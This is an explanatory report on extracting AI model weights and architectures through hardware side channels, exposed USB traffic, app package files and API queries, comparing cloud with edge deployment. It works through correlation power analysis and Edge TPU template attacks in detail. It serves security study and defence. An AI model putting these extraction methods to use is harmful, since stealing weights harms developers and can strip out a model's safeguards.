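# Cloud-hosted and edge-deployed AI models: how well each is protected against hardware-level extraction

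## What is hardware-level extraction, and what do "cloud" and "edge" mean here?

Hardware-level extraction means recovering an AI model's secrets from the chip, memory or wiring of the machine that runs it. Other ways to take a model include copying its file with a stolen password and training an imitation on its answers to thousands of questions. Hardware-level extraction targets the machine itself, so the risk depends heavily on where that machine is and who can get near it.

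Suppose a developer trains a model to recognise people in video and sells it in two forms. In one, the customer's camera sends its pictures over the internet to a data centre, where the model runs and sends back a short answer, such as "someone is at the door". In the other, the developer puts the model inside the camera, which anyone can buy in a shop. The two copies of the model are identical.

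A thief who opens an account with the online service can see the model's answers and time each one. To get closer to the chip, the thief has to enter a guarded building, corrupt someone who works there, or rent space on a shared physical machine and hope the model is running on it. A thief who wants the camera's copy can buy the camera, take it home, feed it any picture, run it for months, and open the case to measure the chip at work. If the camera breaks, the thief can buy another.

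In cloud deployment, a model runs in a data centre and users see only its answers over a network. In edge deployment, it runs on a device at or near its user, outside the developer's physical control. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) lists the reasons companies accept this loss of control: faster responses, a service that keeps working when the network fails, and no need to send users' sensitive data away. The device gives its owner no interface for reading out the model, so a thief would try to extract it by exploiting the physics of the chip.

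### What there is to steal

A model has several secrets, some more valuable than others. Its architecture consists of the network's layers, their types and how they connect. Its hyperparameters, here, are the settings of each layer, such as the size of a filter or the number of units. Developers try many designs before one performs well. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues describe architectures as confidential investments. They recovered the layer sequence and hyperparameters of networks from the magnetic field around a graphics processor's power cable, using a sensor that cost $3. An attacker who knows the design can build a similar network and use it to work out inputs that fool the original.

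That attack did not yield the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, and a design is of little use without them. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) point out in *CSI Neural Network* that the weights separate a good network from a poor one of the same architecture. Qaiss and colleagues assume that their attacker already knows the architecture and needs only the weights, because developers often publish the architecture or an attacker can easily infer it.

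The research organisation RAND calls a model's weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training the largest models at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. The weights contain the result of that work, so whoever steals them skips the research. Many of a model's safeguards are also in the weights, and nothing obliges a thief to keep them in place. The model in a doorbell camera is worth far less, but the same reasoning applies. Batina and colleagues note that a thief who tried to train a similar network instead may lack the training data and may never arrive at the same settings. Weights can also carry traces of the training data, which matters if that data was medical records.

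The remaining target is users' inputs, and the victim is the user. A camera's pictures of a hallway, or the patient record a hospital submits for a diagnosis, pass through the same circuits as the weights. In 2018 Wei and colleagues recovered images of handwritten digits from the power consumption of a chip running a small network, according to a table of early attacks in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021). The attack suited images with plain backgrounds.

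The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weights being stolen by any method as of December 2025. A small case followed in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that criminals broke into Fireworks, a company that hosts AI models for others, partly through an outside cloud provider that ran its development machines. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report for the Chinese outlet DoNews, lists unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers among the data they reached. Neither account describes anyone measuring a chip. The intruders used stolen credentials and a compromised supplier, which shows that attackers can reach weights by more ordinary means than hardware extraction.

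### A small layer, worked through

To see how a chip can leak a weight, it helps to follow one calculation. Most of what a neural network does when it runs is multiply and add. Each artificial neuron multiplies every input by a weight of its own, adds up the products together with one more learned number (the bias), and passes the total through an activation function:

$$y = \text{Activation}\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

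A common activation function, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest alone.

A simple example is a layer with three inputs, two neurons and no bias. The inputs are 3, 5 and 2. The first neuron has the weights 5, 1 and 4, so its total is 3×5 + 5×1 + 2×4 = 28. The second has the weights 2, 6 and 3, so its total is 3×2 + 5×6 + 2×3 = 42. ReLU leaves both totals unchanged, and they become the inputs to the next layer.

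The architecture of this layer can be described in a short phrase: fully connected, three inputs, two neurons, ReLU. Its weights are six separate numbers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons could be described just as briefly, but it would have a million weights to recover.

A chip that handles the inputs one at a time reaches 28 by keeping a running total, which Qaiss and colleagues write as $z_{i+1} = w_i x_i + z_i$. For the neuron with weights 5, 1 and 4, the total goes from 0 to 15, 20 and then 28. The chip holds each total in binary, as a row of ones and zeros, and the pattern depends on the weights. The table shows what happens if the first weight is 2 instead of 5 and everything else stays the same.

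| Step | Total if the first weight is 5 | Ones | Total if the first weight is 2 | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First product | 15 = 001111 | 4 | 6 = 000110 | 2 |
| Add 5×1 | 20 = 010100 | 2 | 11 = 001011 | 3 |
| Add 2×4 | 28 = 011100 | 3 | 19 = 010011 | 3 |

The ones matter because they use energy. When charge moves on or off the gate of a transistor in a chip, current flows, which draws power and gives off electromagnetic radiation. On the small processors that Batina and colleagues studied, the wires that carry data return to all zeros before every instruction, so the power needed to put a value on them rises with the number of ones in it. This number is called the Hamming weight, which is unrelated to a model's weights. For graphics processors and custom circuits, engineers more often count the bits that flip between one value and the next, called the Hamming distance. For example, going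 from 15 to 20 flips four bits, while going from 20 to 28 flips one.

Real weights are rarely whole numbers. A weight of 2.43 is stored in memory as 32 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the scale and 23 for the digits. An 8-bit processor handles it in four pieces. The same principle applies, but there are more bits to account for.

A single reading does little to narrow down a weight. If the weight is a whole number from 1 to 7, a count of two ones after the first product fits 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 equally well. Activity elsewhere on the chip can also hide the effect of a single value. An attacker therefore records many runs with different known inputs and looks for the weight that best explains all of them, which is the idea behind correlation power analysis (CPA).

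Someone who already knows the weights can use the same method to recover the inputs, because multiplication is symmetrical. Batina and colleagues showed that a single recording can then be enough. In a fully connected layer, each input is multiplied by a different weight for every neuron, so one run of the model gives many clues to the same input.

### Side channels and their origin in smart cards

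A side channel is an unintended signal, such as power draw, radio emission or timing, that depends on what a chip computes. A trace is one recording of such a signal during one run of the model. Some side channels require an instrument near the hardware, while others can be measured by software. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes programs that infer what a neighbouring model is doing by monitoring a processor's shared cache, or the delays when a graphics processor switches between customers. Hardware-level extraction also includes more direct methods, such as placing a circuit called an interposer between a processor and its memory to observe the traffic. If that traffic is unencrypted, the attacker can read the model's weights from it.

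The measuring techniques are older than the models. In the 1990s, banks and other issuers gave out smart cards, each containing a secret cryptographic key that the holder might want to extract. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun (1999), in *Differential Power Analysis*, showed that a card's power consumption could reveal its key. The sixteen rounds of the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher then in wide use, were visible on a power trace from a typical card. One bit changed the current by only about 40 millionths of an ampere, several times less than the ordinary variation at that point, so Kocher and colleagues averaged over thousands of traces to detect it. By then they had extracted keys from almost 50 different products.

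Like a card issuer, the maker of an edge device puts a secret in the hands of the person it is meant to be kept from. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) applied these techniques to neural networks on a type of processor common in wearables and surveillance cameras, and recovered both the architecture and the weights of small networks. Earlier side-channel attacks on neural networks had exploited particular design features of the hardware, and Batina and colleagues wanted a general method.

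Extracting a model's weights is easier in one way than extracting a cryptographic key from a smart card, and harder in another. It is easier because a weight that is off in the fourth decimal place is usually still usable, whereas a key is useless unless every bit is right. It is harder because a key is short, while a network may have millions or billions of weights, and the attacker must get each layer roughly right before starting on the next.

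### Locked rooms inside the chip

Two protective technologies come up at every kind of site. The first is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's operator. *Trusted execution environments*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes it as a secure area that runs code in isolation from the rest of the system. Companies have long encrypted data in storage and on the network, but a processor ordinarily has to decrypt data to work on it. A TEE is supposed to protect the data while it is decrypted.

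Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about what it is and what software it runs. It is used to decide whether to release a key to that hardware. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document for internet engineers, gives the example of a manufacturer that ships devices with an encrypted model inside. The protected part of the device sends evidence about its state to the manufacturer's service, which releases the decryption key only if the evidence is satisfactory. The possible attackers in this example include the customer who bought the device.

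*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, applies the same sequence to a rented cloud machine, where the aim is to keep out the cloud company's own privileged software. It treats the model and the data the model processes as separate assets, which may well have different owners. In both settings, the check establishes that the right software is running on the right chip, but it does not rule out someone holding a probe next to the chip.

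### From the data centre to the shop shelf

"Cloud" and "edge" are two ends of a scale, and much of the industry falls between them. The words usually describe how far the computer is from the user, but for extraction, what matters is who has physical access to it.

The provider's own data centre is at one end of the range, and there the model's developer controls the building, the staff and the machines. The rented cloud is next. Another company owns the machines and its technicians can touch them, and the hardware may also run software for another customer, called a co-tenant. Developers who would prefer to use only their own data centres often cannot. *CloakLM* (2026) observes that training tends to run on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, while answering users' requests means spreading copies of the model over rented processors, shared data centres and distant regions. Those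 copies stay unchanged across millions of requests, which is ideal for an attacker who needs many traces of the same weights.

A model on the customer's premises is further towards the edge. A hospital that does not want patient records to leave the building might buy a server with the model installed. The hardware may be identical to a data centre's, but the hospital controls physical access to it. Roadside equipment, such as a computer in a street cabinet that reads number plates, is further still. The operator who owns it may be trustworthy, but nobody watches the cabinet at night. Consumer devices such as phones, cars and cameras are at the far end, and their owners may be the ones trying to extract the model.

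The order of the middle steps is debatable. A server in a customer's basement is more exposed than a locked cabinet belonging to the city if the developer is worried about a dishonest customer, but less exposed if the worry is a passing stranger. A product can also sit at more than one step. For example, a phone can run a small model itself and send harder questions to a data centre, so its maker has a different model to protect in each place.

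## What can an attacker reach in each location?

To compare the two locations, it helps to divide access to a machine into five degrees, from the most remote to the closest.

With the most remote kind of access, an attacker can send the model inputs, read its answers and time them. At the next level, the attacker can run software on the same machine and observe the effects of other programs. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this second kind on a phone's graphics processor. The attack identified a network's architecture from how long each operation took, with 97.2% accuracy even when the names of the operations were disguised.

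The other three degrees require someone to be on site. Standing nearby means being close enough to pick up a chip's emissions without touching the device. Touching the device means handling it with the case closed, for instance by plugging something into a port, taking measurements at the power cable or switching it off and on. Opening it means removing the case and, if necessary, the packaging around the chip.

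| Degree of access | Who has it in the cloud | Who has it at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Any customer, and anyone using a customer's stolen password or key | The owner, and anyone who borrows the device |
| Running software on the same machine | The provider's administrators, an intruder, and a co-tenant if customers share machines | The owner, and any app or malware on the device |
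| Standing nearby | Data-centre staff, contractors and visitors | The owner, other people in the building, and passers-by if the device is in a public place |
| Touching the device | Technicians, and suppliers before delivery | The owner, a repairer or a thief |
| Opening the device | A technician with enough time alone, or someone who takes a machine away | The owner, or anyone who buys or steals a unit |

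A person can have one degree of access without the others. A cleaner may be able to touch a server but not log in to it, and a remote customer can only query the model. The owner of an edge device comes closest to having all five, although some makers lock their devices so that the owner has to defeat the lock before running their own software.

RAND (2024) drew up a list of ways to steal the weights of leading models, which developers mostly keep in data centres. It contains 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine categories. RAND interviewed 32 experts, searched for real cases and concluded that attackers had already used the vast majority of these routes against some digital system. Seven of them involve unauthorised physical access:

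- walking up to a sensitive machine
- leaving infected USB sticks or similar devices for staff to find
- getting at staff equipment in homes, hotels or airports
- defeating electronic locks and cameras
- breaking through a device's own physical protections
- an armed break-in
- a military takeover

The list is more than two years old, and RAND expected new routes to appear. Some of the physical routes are fairly ordinary. RAND cites cases in which attackers posed as overnight janitors at a London bank to install devices that record keystrokes, and robbers broke into a Chicago data facility four times in two years.

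Someone who has bought a camera with the model inside faces only one of the seven obstacles, the device's own physical protection, if it has any. RAND lists drilling, acid and freezing among the methods for defeating such protection, and thinks probably only large organisations that do this work at scale develop the skill. But RAND was writing about specialised security hardware, and a cheap camera may have no comparable protection.

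### What ownership adds to closeness

A technician who has ten minutes alone with a cloud server may have the same physical access to its chip as the owner of an edge camera has to the chip inside the camera, but the owner is in a much better position to carry out an attack.

One advantage of owning the device is time. For the master's thesis *Side-Channel Attacks against Neural Network Hardware Accelerators*, Treff (2021) searched for the best position for an electromagnetic probe over a small AI device. A motorised table moved the device in steps of a quarter of a millimetre, and Treff ran the model once at each of 6,240 positions. An owner can spend weeks on preparation like this, while a technician with access to a server rack would have to explain it to colleagues.

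The owner also chooses the model's inputs. In the earlier example, the neuron with weights 5, 1 and 4 produced a total of 28, which depends on all three weights. If the owner feeds in 3, 0 and 0 instead of 3, 5 and 2, the total is 15 and depends only on the first weight. The inputs 0, 3 and 0 isolate the second. Treff, Tiemann and colleagues (2021) describe this procedure in *Extracting Machine Learning Models from IoT ML Accelerators* and confirm that it can recover 32-bit weights on a small ARM processor. It is simplest for the first layer, because later layers take their inputs from the layers before them. A cloud customer can often choose inputs just as freely, but has no trace to compare them with.

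The owner of an edge device can also attack it unobserved. A cloud provider can log every request and close an account that sends millions of unusual ones, but a camera's maker receives no data from it once the owner disconnects it from the internet.

Finally, the owner can buy more units of the same product, which helps with attacks that require practising on known models. *SoK*, a survey of AI on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes how Liu and Wang ran public models on a device, recorded its power draw and trained a classifier to recognise architectures from the recordings. They then used the classifier on a model whose design they did not know. Spare units also let the owner try methods that destroy the device. The survey treats observing a running model as practical on the attacker's own phone and much more demanding on someone else's.

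### A model copied from a USB cable

An attacker at the edge may not need any of these advantages, because the model sometimes passes through a point where it can be read. Treff found such a point in Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a USB stick that speeds up neural networks on low-powered computers. Intel suggested it for smart cameras, drones and smart-home devices.

The computer that uses the stick has to load the model onto it. The computer first sends the stick its basic software, and the stick restarts. The computer then converts the model into a single block of data and sends it over USB in one burst. Treff recorded the traffic between the computer and the stick. An attacker who missed the burst could unplug the stick and plug it back in to trigger another.

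The block contained a description of the model's input and output, a list of processing steps with their types and settings, and a long section holding the weights and biases. Intel had not documented the layout, so Treff worked it out from the source code of Intel's software and from the recorded data. Each step in the list included the position of its weights, which was enough to reassemble the layers in order. The attack did not require statistical analysis or running the model.

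Treff tested the result on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The original and the copy gave the same answer on 69,999 of 70,000 images. The exception was an untidy 9, which the copy classified correctly and the original classified as a 4. The original scored the image 49.95% for 4 and 48.41% for 9, while the copy scored it 48.97% for 4 and 49.37% for 9. Treff attributed the difference to rounding in the stick's 16-bit arithmetic.

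The thesis calls the recovery perfect, which is fair for a network of this kind. However, Treff fully rebuilt only selected smaller networks, and some layers were recovered in a different but mathematically equivalent form. The method also requires the model to cross an exposed cable unencrypted, so it would fail against a product that encrypts the transfer or keeps the model inside the chip that runs it.

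Treff also tried side-channel attacks on the same stick, measuring its power use and electromagnetic emissions. A single trace showed the order of the layers and their rough sizes, but attempts to recover even one weight failed. When Treff and colleagues presented the project later that year, they were still trying to recover the weights, using an oscilloscope that cost less than $500. One difficulty was that the chip does many calculations at once, so it was hard to isolate a single multiplication. Listening to the cable, by contrast, yielded the whole model. RAND's list has a separate entry for eavesdropping and wiretaps, with capturing weights in transit as an example.

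### Models that ship as files

An attacker may not need a cable to extract a model from a phone app, because the model is often a file in the package that users download. In November 2024, Google introduced SafetyCore, an Android service that detects nudity in pictures without sending them off the phone. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) searched the service's files and found its model. It was easy to spot because it was in TensorFlow Lite, a common Google format for phone models that has a standard label near the start of each file.

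In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 63,121 apps from Google Play and found 403 with TensorFlow Lite models. Only 21 of the 1,366 models in these apps were encrypted. The researchers were developing a tool that would let app stores add hidden ownership marks to models, and they had to extract the models first.

The team copied all 1,345 unencrypted models. An app has to decrypt its model before using it, so the team ran the apps with encrypted models and copied the decrypted versions from the phone's memory. This worked for 19 of the 21 encrypted models, while an earlier method worked for seven. One of the encrypted models belonged to an app for identifying skin cancer that had more than 100,000 downloads.

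A success rate of 1,364 out of 1,366 probably overstates how exposed phone models are. The team searched for recognisable keywords and file names, so a well-disguised model would never have entered the count. They also chose types of app likely to use image recognition, and considered only one format. Other studies found lower rates:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
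| Sun and colleagues (2021), as summarised in *NeuroDeX* (2025) | Apps that use machine learning | 41% had no protection, and 66% of the protected ones still gave up their models |
| A 2024 study described by Tsiatsikas and colleagues | More than 200,000 Android apps, from which the researchers extracted 16,500 models | 48.81% success from app packages, or 33.83% for unique models |
| Huang and colleagues (*THEMIS*, 2025) | 1,366 TensorFlow Lite models in 403 apps | 99.9% extracted |

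If Sun and colleagues' two percentages both refer to apps, about four in five of those apps had models that could be copied. The three studies counted different things, so they do not show a trend. In each, though, people with no measuring equipment could copy a large share of the models they found.

The 2024 study also found that more elaborate methods, which took models from memory or through side channels, worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps. According to the *SoK* survey, one reason is that custom encryption, or unusual software for running the model, can leave an attacker with a file that is hard to identify or use. However, an attacker does not always need a clean copy of the model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe DeMistify, a tool that finds the parts of an app that run its model and operates them by script. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps.

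Some of these copies are worth little because many developers start from public models that anyone can download. Other apps contain no model. *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2024) identified 56,682 AI apps, including some that send data to a cloud service, in an archive of about 7.3 million apps.

Apps that rely on cloud-hosted models can leak credentials. Help Net Security's *Hundreds of AI-powered iOS apps found exposing credentials* reports that researchers at Wake Forest University studied 444 iPhone apps with language-model features and found that 282 exposed credentials or another way into the service behind the app. An attacker who finds such a credential may be able to query the model at the developer's expense, but the weights stay in the data centre.

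### What remains possible against a data centre

Most attackers of a cloud-hosted model have no physical access to the hardware, cannot choose it and have limited time on it. A customer cannot decide which machine will run a request, restart it when they want or buy a second one to practise on. The weights are also harder to copy out because they can be far larger. Most of the phone models that Huang and colleagues extracted for *THEMIS* were smaller than 30 megabytes, while RAND expected the largest models to take up terabytes. One terabyte is more than 30,000 times as much data, and a transfer of that size is easier to notice and stop.

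But 31 of RAND's 38 routes fall outside its category of unauthorised physical access. Many are common in other kinds of hacking, such as exploiting unpatched software, finding a less secure copy of the data, or using stolen credentials, as the intruders at Fireworks did. RAND also lists side channels, although many experts think the full weights are too large to leak that way. A short key that decrypts the weights is a more realistic target.

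Insiders are harder to exclude because data centres need staff. RAND's experts disagreed about many of the attack routes but generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger. RAND points out that a spy can recruit an employee by posing as someone else and inventing a cause that suits the employee's beliefs, such as making the company more open. If the employee is a technician, the spy also gains physical access to the machine through them.

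### Estimating a model's design from its answers

Queries are the only kind of access that a provider cannot remove without closing the service. An attacker can use them to train an imitation of the model, a method called distillation, or to try to calculate facts about the original. RAND's experts disagreed on whether such calculations could recover the weights, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

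So far, researchers have had more success with the architecture. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token, it gives every entry in its vocabulary a score:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is a list of $d$ numbers that the model has computed from the text so far, and $\mathbf{W}$ is the table of weights in its last layer. The hidden dimension, $d$, is one of the model's main hyperparameters. The result, $\mathbf{z}$, contains a score for each token in the vocabulary, which might have 100,000 entries when $d$ is only 4,000.

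This mismatch reveals $d$. If $d$ were 2, an attacker who had the scores for two suitably different prompts would find that the scores for any third prompt were a weighted sum of those two lists. If $d$ is 4,000, the same happens after 4,000 suitably different prompts. An attacker who can see complete lists of scores can therefore find $d$ by counting how many are independent of one another.

Two teams used this idea in 2024, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Carlini and colleagues, also recovered the last layer's weights, apart from an unknown rotation. Both teams relied on a setting that let customers raise or lower the score of a chosen token. Major providers have since removed or restricted that setting.

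Ellis and colleagues developed an attack, NightVision, that does not need this setting. It is designed for services that reveal only the probability of the token they chose, and it requires the attacker to be able to time the response. The attacker starts with prompts that almost any token might follow. Strings of unusual characters, such as emoji or Braille, work well. The attacker sends each prompt many times, records the tokens and their probabilities, and keeps the tokens that appeared under every prompt. This produces a complete table in which the attacker can look for the hidden dimension as before, though the signal is noisier.

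The second stage uses the delay before the first token, which grows with the length of the prompt, the hidden dimension and the number of layers. An attacker who has estimated the hidden dimension can use this delay to estimate the number of layers and the total number of weights.

NightVision estimates a model's hidden dimension, depth and total size, but does not recover its weights. Ellis and colleagues tested it on 32 open models, whose true designs they could check. Its estimate of the hidden dimension was off by 23% on average, but was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. For models with at least three billion weights, its estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53% on average when its estimate of the hidden dimension was accurate.

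It also needs very many queries, because every useful token has to appear at least once for every prompt. Ellis and colleagues derived a formula for the number of samples needed in the ideal case where all tokens are equally likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a hidden dimension of 4,000 and 4,000 prompts, it gives roughly 700,000 samples per prompt, or almost three billion in total. In practice, they found that models with billions of weights required more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost over $200,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. A rival company could afford that, but the provider would have many chances to notice the same strange prompts being repeated.

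A provider could block the first stage by withholding all probabilities, and make the second less precise by varying its response times. The text of the answers would still reveal something about the model's size. Ellis and colleagues describe a separate method, published by Li in 2026, in which the attacker asks a model obscure factual questions. Larger models can store more facts, so the attacker can estimate the number of weights from the share of correct answers, after calibrating the test on open models of known size.

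## What has been extracted from edge chips at close range?

Researchers using a probe on or just above the hardware have recovered almost every layer setting of 18 networks from a Google chip, and thousands of weights from small Nvidia graphics processors. The Nvidia weights all came from a network's first one or two layers. As of November 2026, Qaiss and colleagues knew of no attack that had recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device.

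Most of the attacks on weights use correlation power analysis (CPA), so it is worth going through the method on a single weight.

### Finding one weight by correlation

The attacker lists every value the weight could have, then runs the model many times with different known inputs and records a trace each time. For each candidate value, they calculate what the chip's running total would have been in every run. They count the ones in that total (the Hamming weight) or the bits that flip when it replaces the previous total (the Hamming distance). These counts are predictions of the signal, and the best candidate is the one whose predictions correlate most closely with the measurements across runs.

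The usual measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})(t_i - \bar{t})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})^2 \, \sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the prediction for run $i$, $t_i$ is the signal in that run, and $\bar{h}$ and $\bar{t}$ are their averages. A result of 1 means the predictions and signals move exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The formula measures each list relative to its own average and spread, so the attacker does not need to know how much current a single bit draws.

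The neuron in the earlier example has weights 5, 1 and 4. In this example, the attacker knows only that the first weight is a whole number from 1 to 7. They run the model six times, changing the first input each time, and read the signal when the chip stores the first product. The signal values below are invented, and each is 10 units, plus 2 for every 1 in the binary form of the true product, plus or minus at most 1 unit of noise.

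| First input | Signal | Ones if the weight is 1, 2 or 4 | Ones if it is 3 or 6 | Ones if it is 5 | Ones if it is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 17 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 19 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 11 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 13 | 13 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Correlation with signal** | | 0.12 | −0.21 | **0.92** | 0.12 |

The correct weight fits the readings far better than the other candidates, even though all but one of the readings are noisy. Much of the evidence comes from the last two rows. If the weight is 5, an input of 11 gives 55, which has five 1s in binary (110111), while an input of 13 gives 65, which has only two (1000001). Of the candidates, only a weight of 5 would explain the sharp drop in the signal between those two runs.

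Some candidates share a column because doubling a whole number in binary moves its ones to the left. If the true weight were 2, the attacker could not distinguish it from 1 or 4 with this test, and would have to keep all three and check which fits the later totals.

Once the attacker has the first weight, they can go on to the second. If the first two inputs are 3 and 5, the chip holds 15 before it adds the second product. A second weight of 1 would take the total to 20 and flip four bits, while a weight of 2 would take it to 25 and flip three. If all the inputs varied from run to run, the attacker can reuse the same traces, looking at a later moment in each. But a mistake in the first weight makes every later prediction less reliable.

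A real trace contains thousands of readings, and the attacker may not know which of them belongs to the multiplication. The attacker can calculate the correlation at every point and look for a peak. Real weights also have many more possible values. An 8-bit weight has 256, a 16-bit floating-point weight between −5 and 5 has 35,330, and a 32-bit weight has more than four billion.

### Small networks on microcontrollers

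CSI NN, the 2019 attack that brought these methods to neural networks, mainly targeted an 8-bit microcontroller, a simple processor that does one operation at a time. In the 2018 version, Batina and colleagues opened the chip's package and held a small electromagnetic probe over it. To limit the number of candidates, they assumed that a weight was no larger than 5 and tried values 0.01 apart, recovering the sign separately. They used 1,000 traces for each weight they tested. In one case, the attack returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89.

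Much of the architecture was visible in the trace. Multiplications and activation functions left different patterns, so the neurons could be counted. The activation functions also took different amounts of time. ReLU took about 6 microseconds on average, while softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, took more than 800. Sigmoid and tanh had similar averages, but their timing varied with the input in different ways.

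The boundaries between layers were harder to identify. Batina and colleagues used correlation power analysis (CPA) for this too. They tested whether a neuron's signal was better explained by the model's inputs or by the outputs of neurons they had already recovered. The stronger correlation showed which layer the neuron was in.

*BlackJack* (2023), which proposes a defence, describes a replication of the attack. The attack's success on more modern chips is less certain. Batina and colleagues also presented results on a 32-bit ARM processor, but *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) lists the attack's recovery of weights on that chip as unsuccessful. Other early attacks required more favourable conditions. According to *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, Maji and colleagues recovered weights and biases from timing visible in power traces, but they had to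 know the architecture and switch off the microcontroller's other functions.

More recently, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered a 32-bit weight exactly in *Guess My Weight*. They used templates, which are statistical descriptions of the signal a chip produces when it handles known values. They recorded 50,000 traces from 500 networks with random weights to learn the signal for each Hamming weight (the number of 1s in a binary value). They then measured a network with a fixed weight of 1.43 and looked for the value that made the new traces most likely. To avoid testing billions of candidates in full, they started with only the leading bits and added the rest once they found a promising region.

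With 171 traces of the target network, the attack found all 32 bits correctly 99% of the time, and with 263 or more it never failed. That is very efficient, but the result covers only one of the 67 weights in a tiny network. That weight was the easiest to reach because it was used in the first multiplication of the run and the attacker chose the number it was multiplied by. Fillo and colleagues also made the practice recordings on the same board they later attacked, and the board's software signalled the start of each run.

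### When a chip does many sums at once

AI chips do many multiplications at once, so a probe or power meter picks up their combined signal. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this parallelism defeats correlation power analysis (CPA). They built versions with different numbers of multiplying units on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure.

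With a single unit, the attack worked after about 20,000 traces. It failed on the first product of a weight and an input because the chip was loading the next input at the same time, which drowned out the signal. The researchers instead had to guess the first two weights together, testing 65,536 pairs. With eight or more units, wrong guesses scored higher than any of the right ones, even with 100,000 traces. In a simulation with no measurement noise, the attack worked with up to about 15 units.

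The extra units add noise and also make it hard to separate one weight from another. In this design, every unit multiplies the same input by a different weight, so the units' power use tends to rise and fall together. Brosch and colleagues conclude that an attacker facing a larger array needs a probe small enough to pick up only a few units at a time. That is one reason to remove a chip's fan and heat sink and work right at its surface.

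Convolutional layers, common in image recognition, give the attacker an advantage that this experiment did not include. Each layer slides the same small filter across a whole picture, so many units may use the same weight on different inputs. An attacker who can predict several of those units at once can count their activity as signal instead of noise.

### Layer designs from Google's Edge TPU

Kurian and colleagues attacked the Edge TPU, a Google chip built to run neural networks on small devices. Google has not published the chip's internal design. The researchers removed the fan and heat sink from a development board, scanned the chip in a ten-by-ten grid, and placed the probe where the signal was strongest. They wanted the network's architecture and hyperparameters, so they did not need to isolate individual multiplications. Each layer leaves a recognisable pattern in the trace that varies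 with the layer's settings.

Earlier attackers had trained classifiers to recognise such patterns, but a classifier fails on designs that were not in its training data. Training one on every possible design is impractical because a layer's pattern depends on the layers before it. Kurian and colleagues recorded traces from two identical pooling layers, which shrink the data passing through a network. The one that followed a layer with 32 filters had more data to process than the one that followed a layer with 8, so their traces looked very different.

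They counted 5,528 possible configurations for each layer:

- 432 for a convolutional layer
- 48 for a depthwise convolution, which filters each channel of the data separately
- 48 for a pooling layer
- 5,000 for a fully connected layer with up to 1,000 units and one of five activation functions

A network with $N$ layers and $K$ options for each layer has $K^N$ possible configurations. Kurian and colleagues avoided making a template for every configuration by building templates during the attack, one layer at a time, which reduced the number needed to $N \times K$. They recorded the target model's trace once, then loaded a test model for each of the 5,528 possible first layers and recorded those on the same chip. The template that correlated best with the target's trace identified the first layer and showed where it began. They fixed that layer in all their test models, tried every option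 for the second, and continued until they had matched the whole trace.

| Layers | Networks to test if all layers are guessed together | Templates to test one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 31 million | 11,056 |
| 28 | A number with 105 digits | 154,784 |
| 242 | A number with 906 digits | 1,337,776 |

The two longer examples are the smallest and largest of the 18 networks that Kurian and colleagues tested. They recovered 14 of the networks without errors, and their average accuracy across all 18 was 99.91%. The mistakes in the other four were small. In MobileNet V2, an image classifier, they got one of 308 hyperparameters wrong, reading a layer of 965 units as 963.

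That score leaves out part of the architecture. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers combine the output of the previous layer with that of a much earlier one. The trace showed that two outputs had been combined, but not where the second came from. Kurian and colleagues partly solved this by setting some of the target's weights to zero, but a real attacker would need another method to do that. They assumed that the attacker guessed these connections correctly when they calculated their accuracy figures. They could still identify the next layer after a wrong guess, but the copied design would have had a faulty connection.

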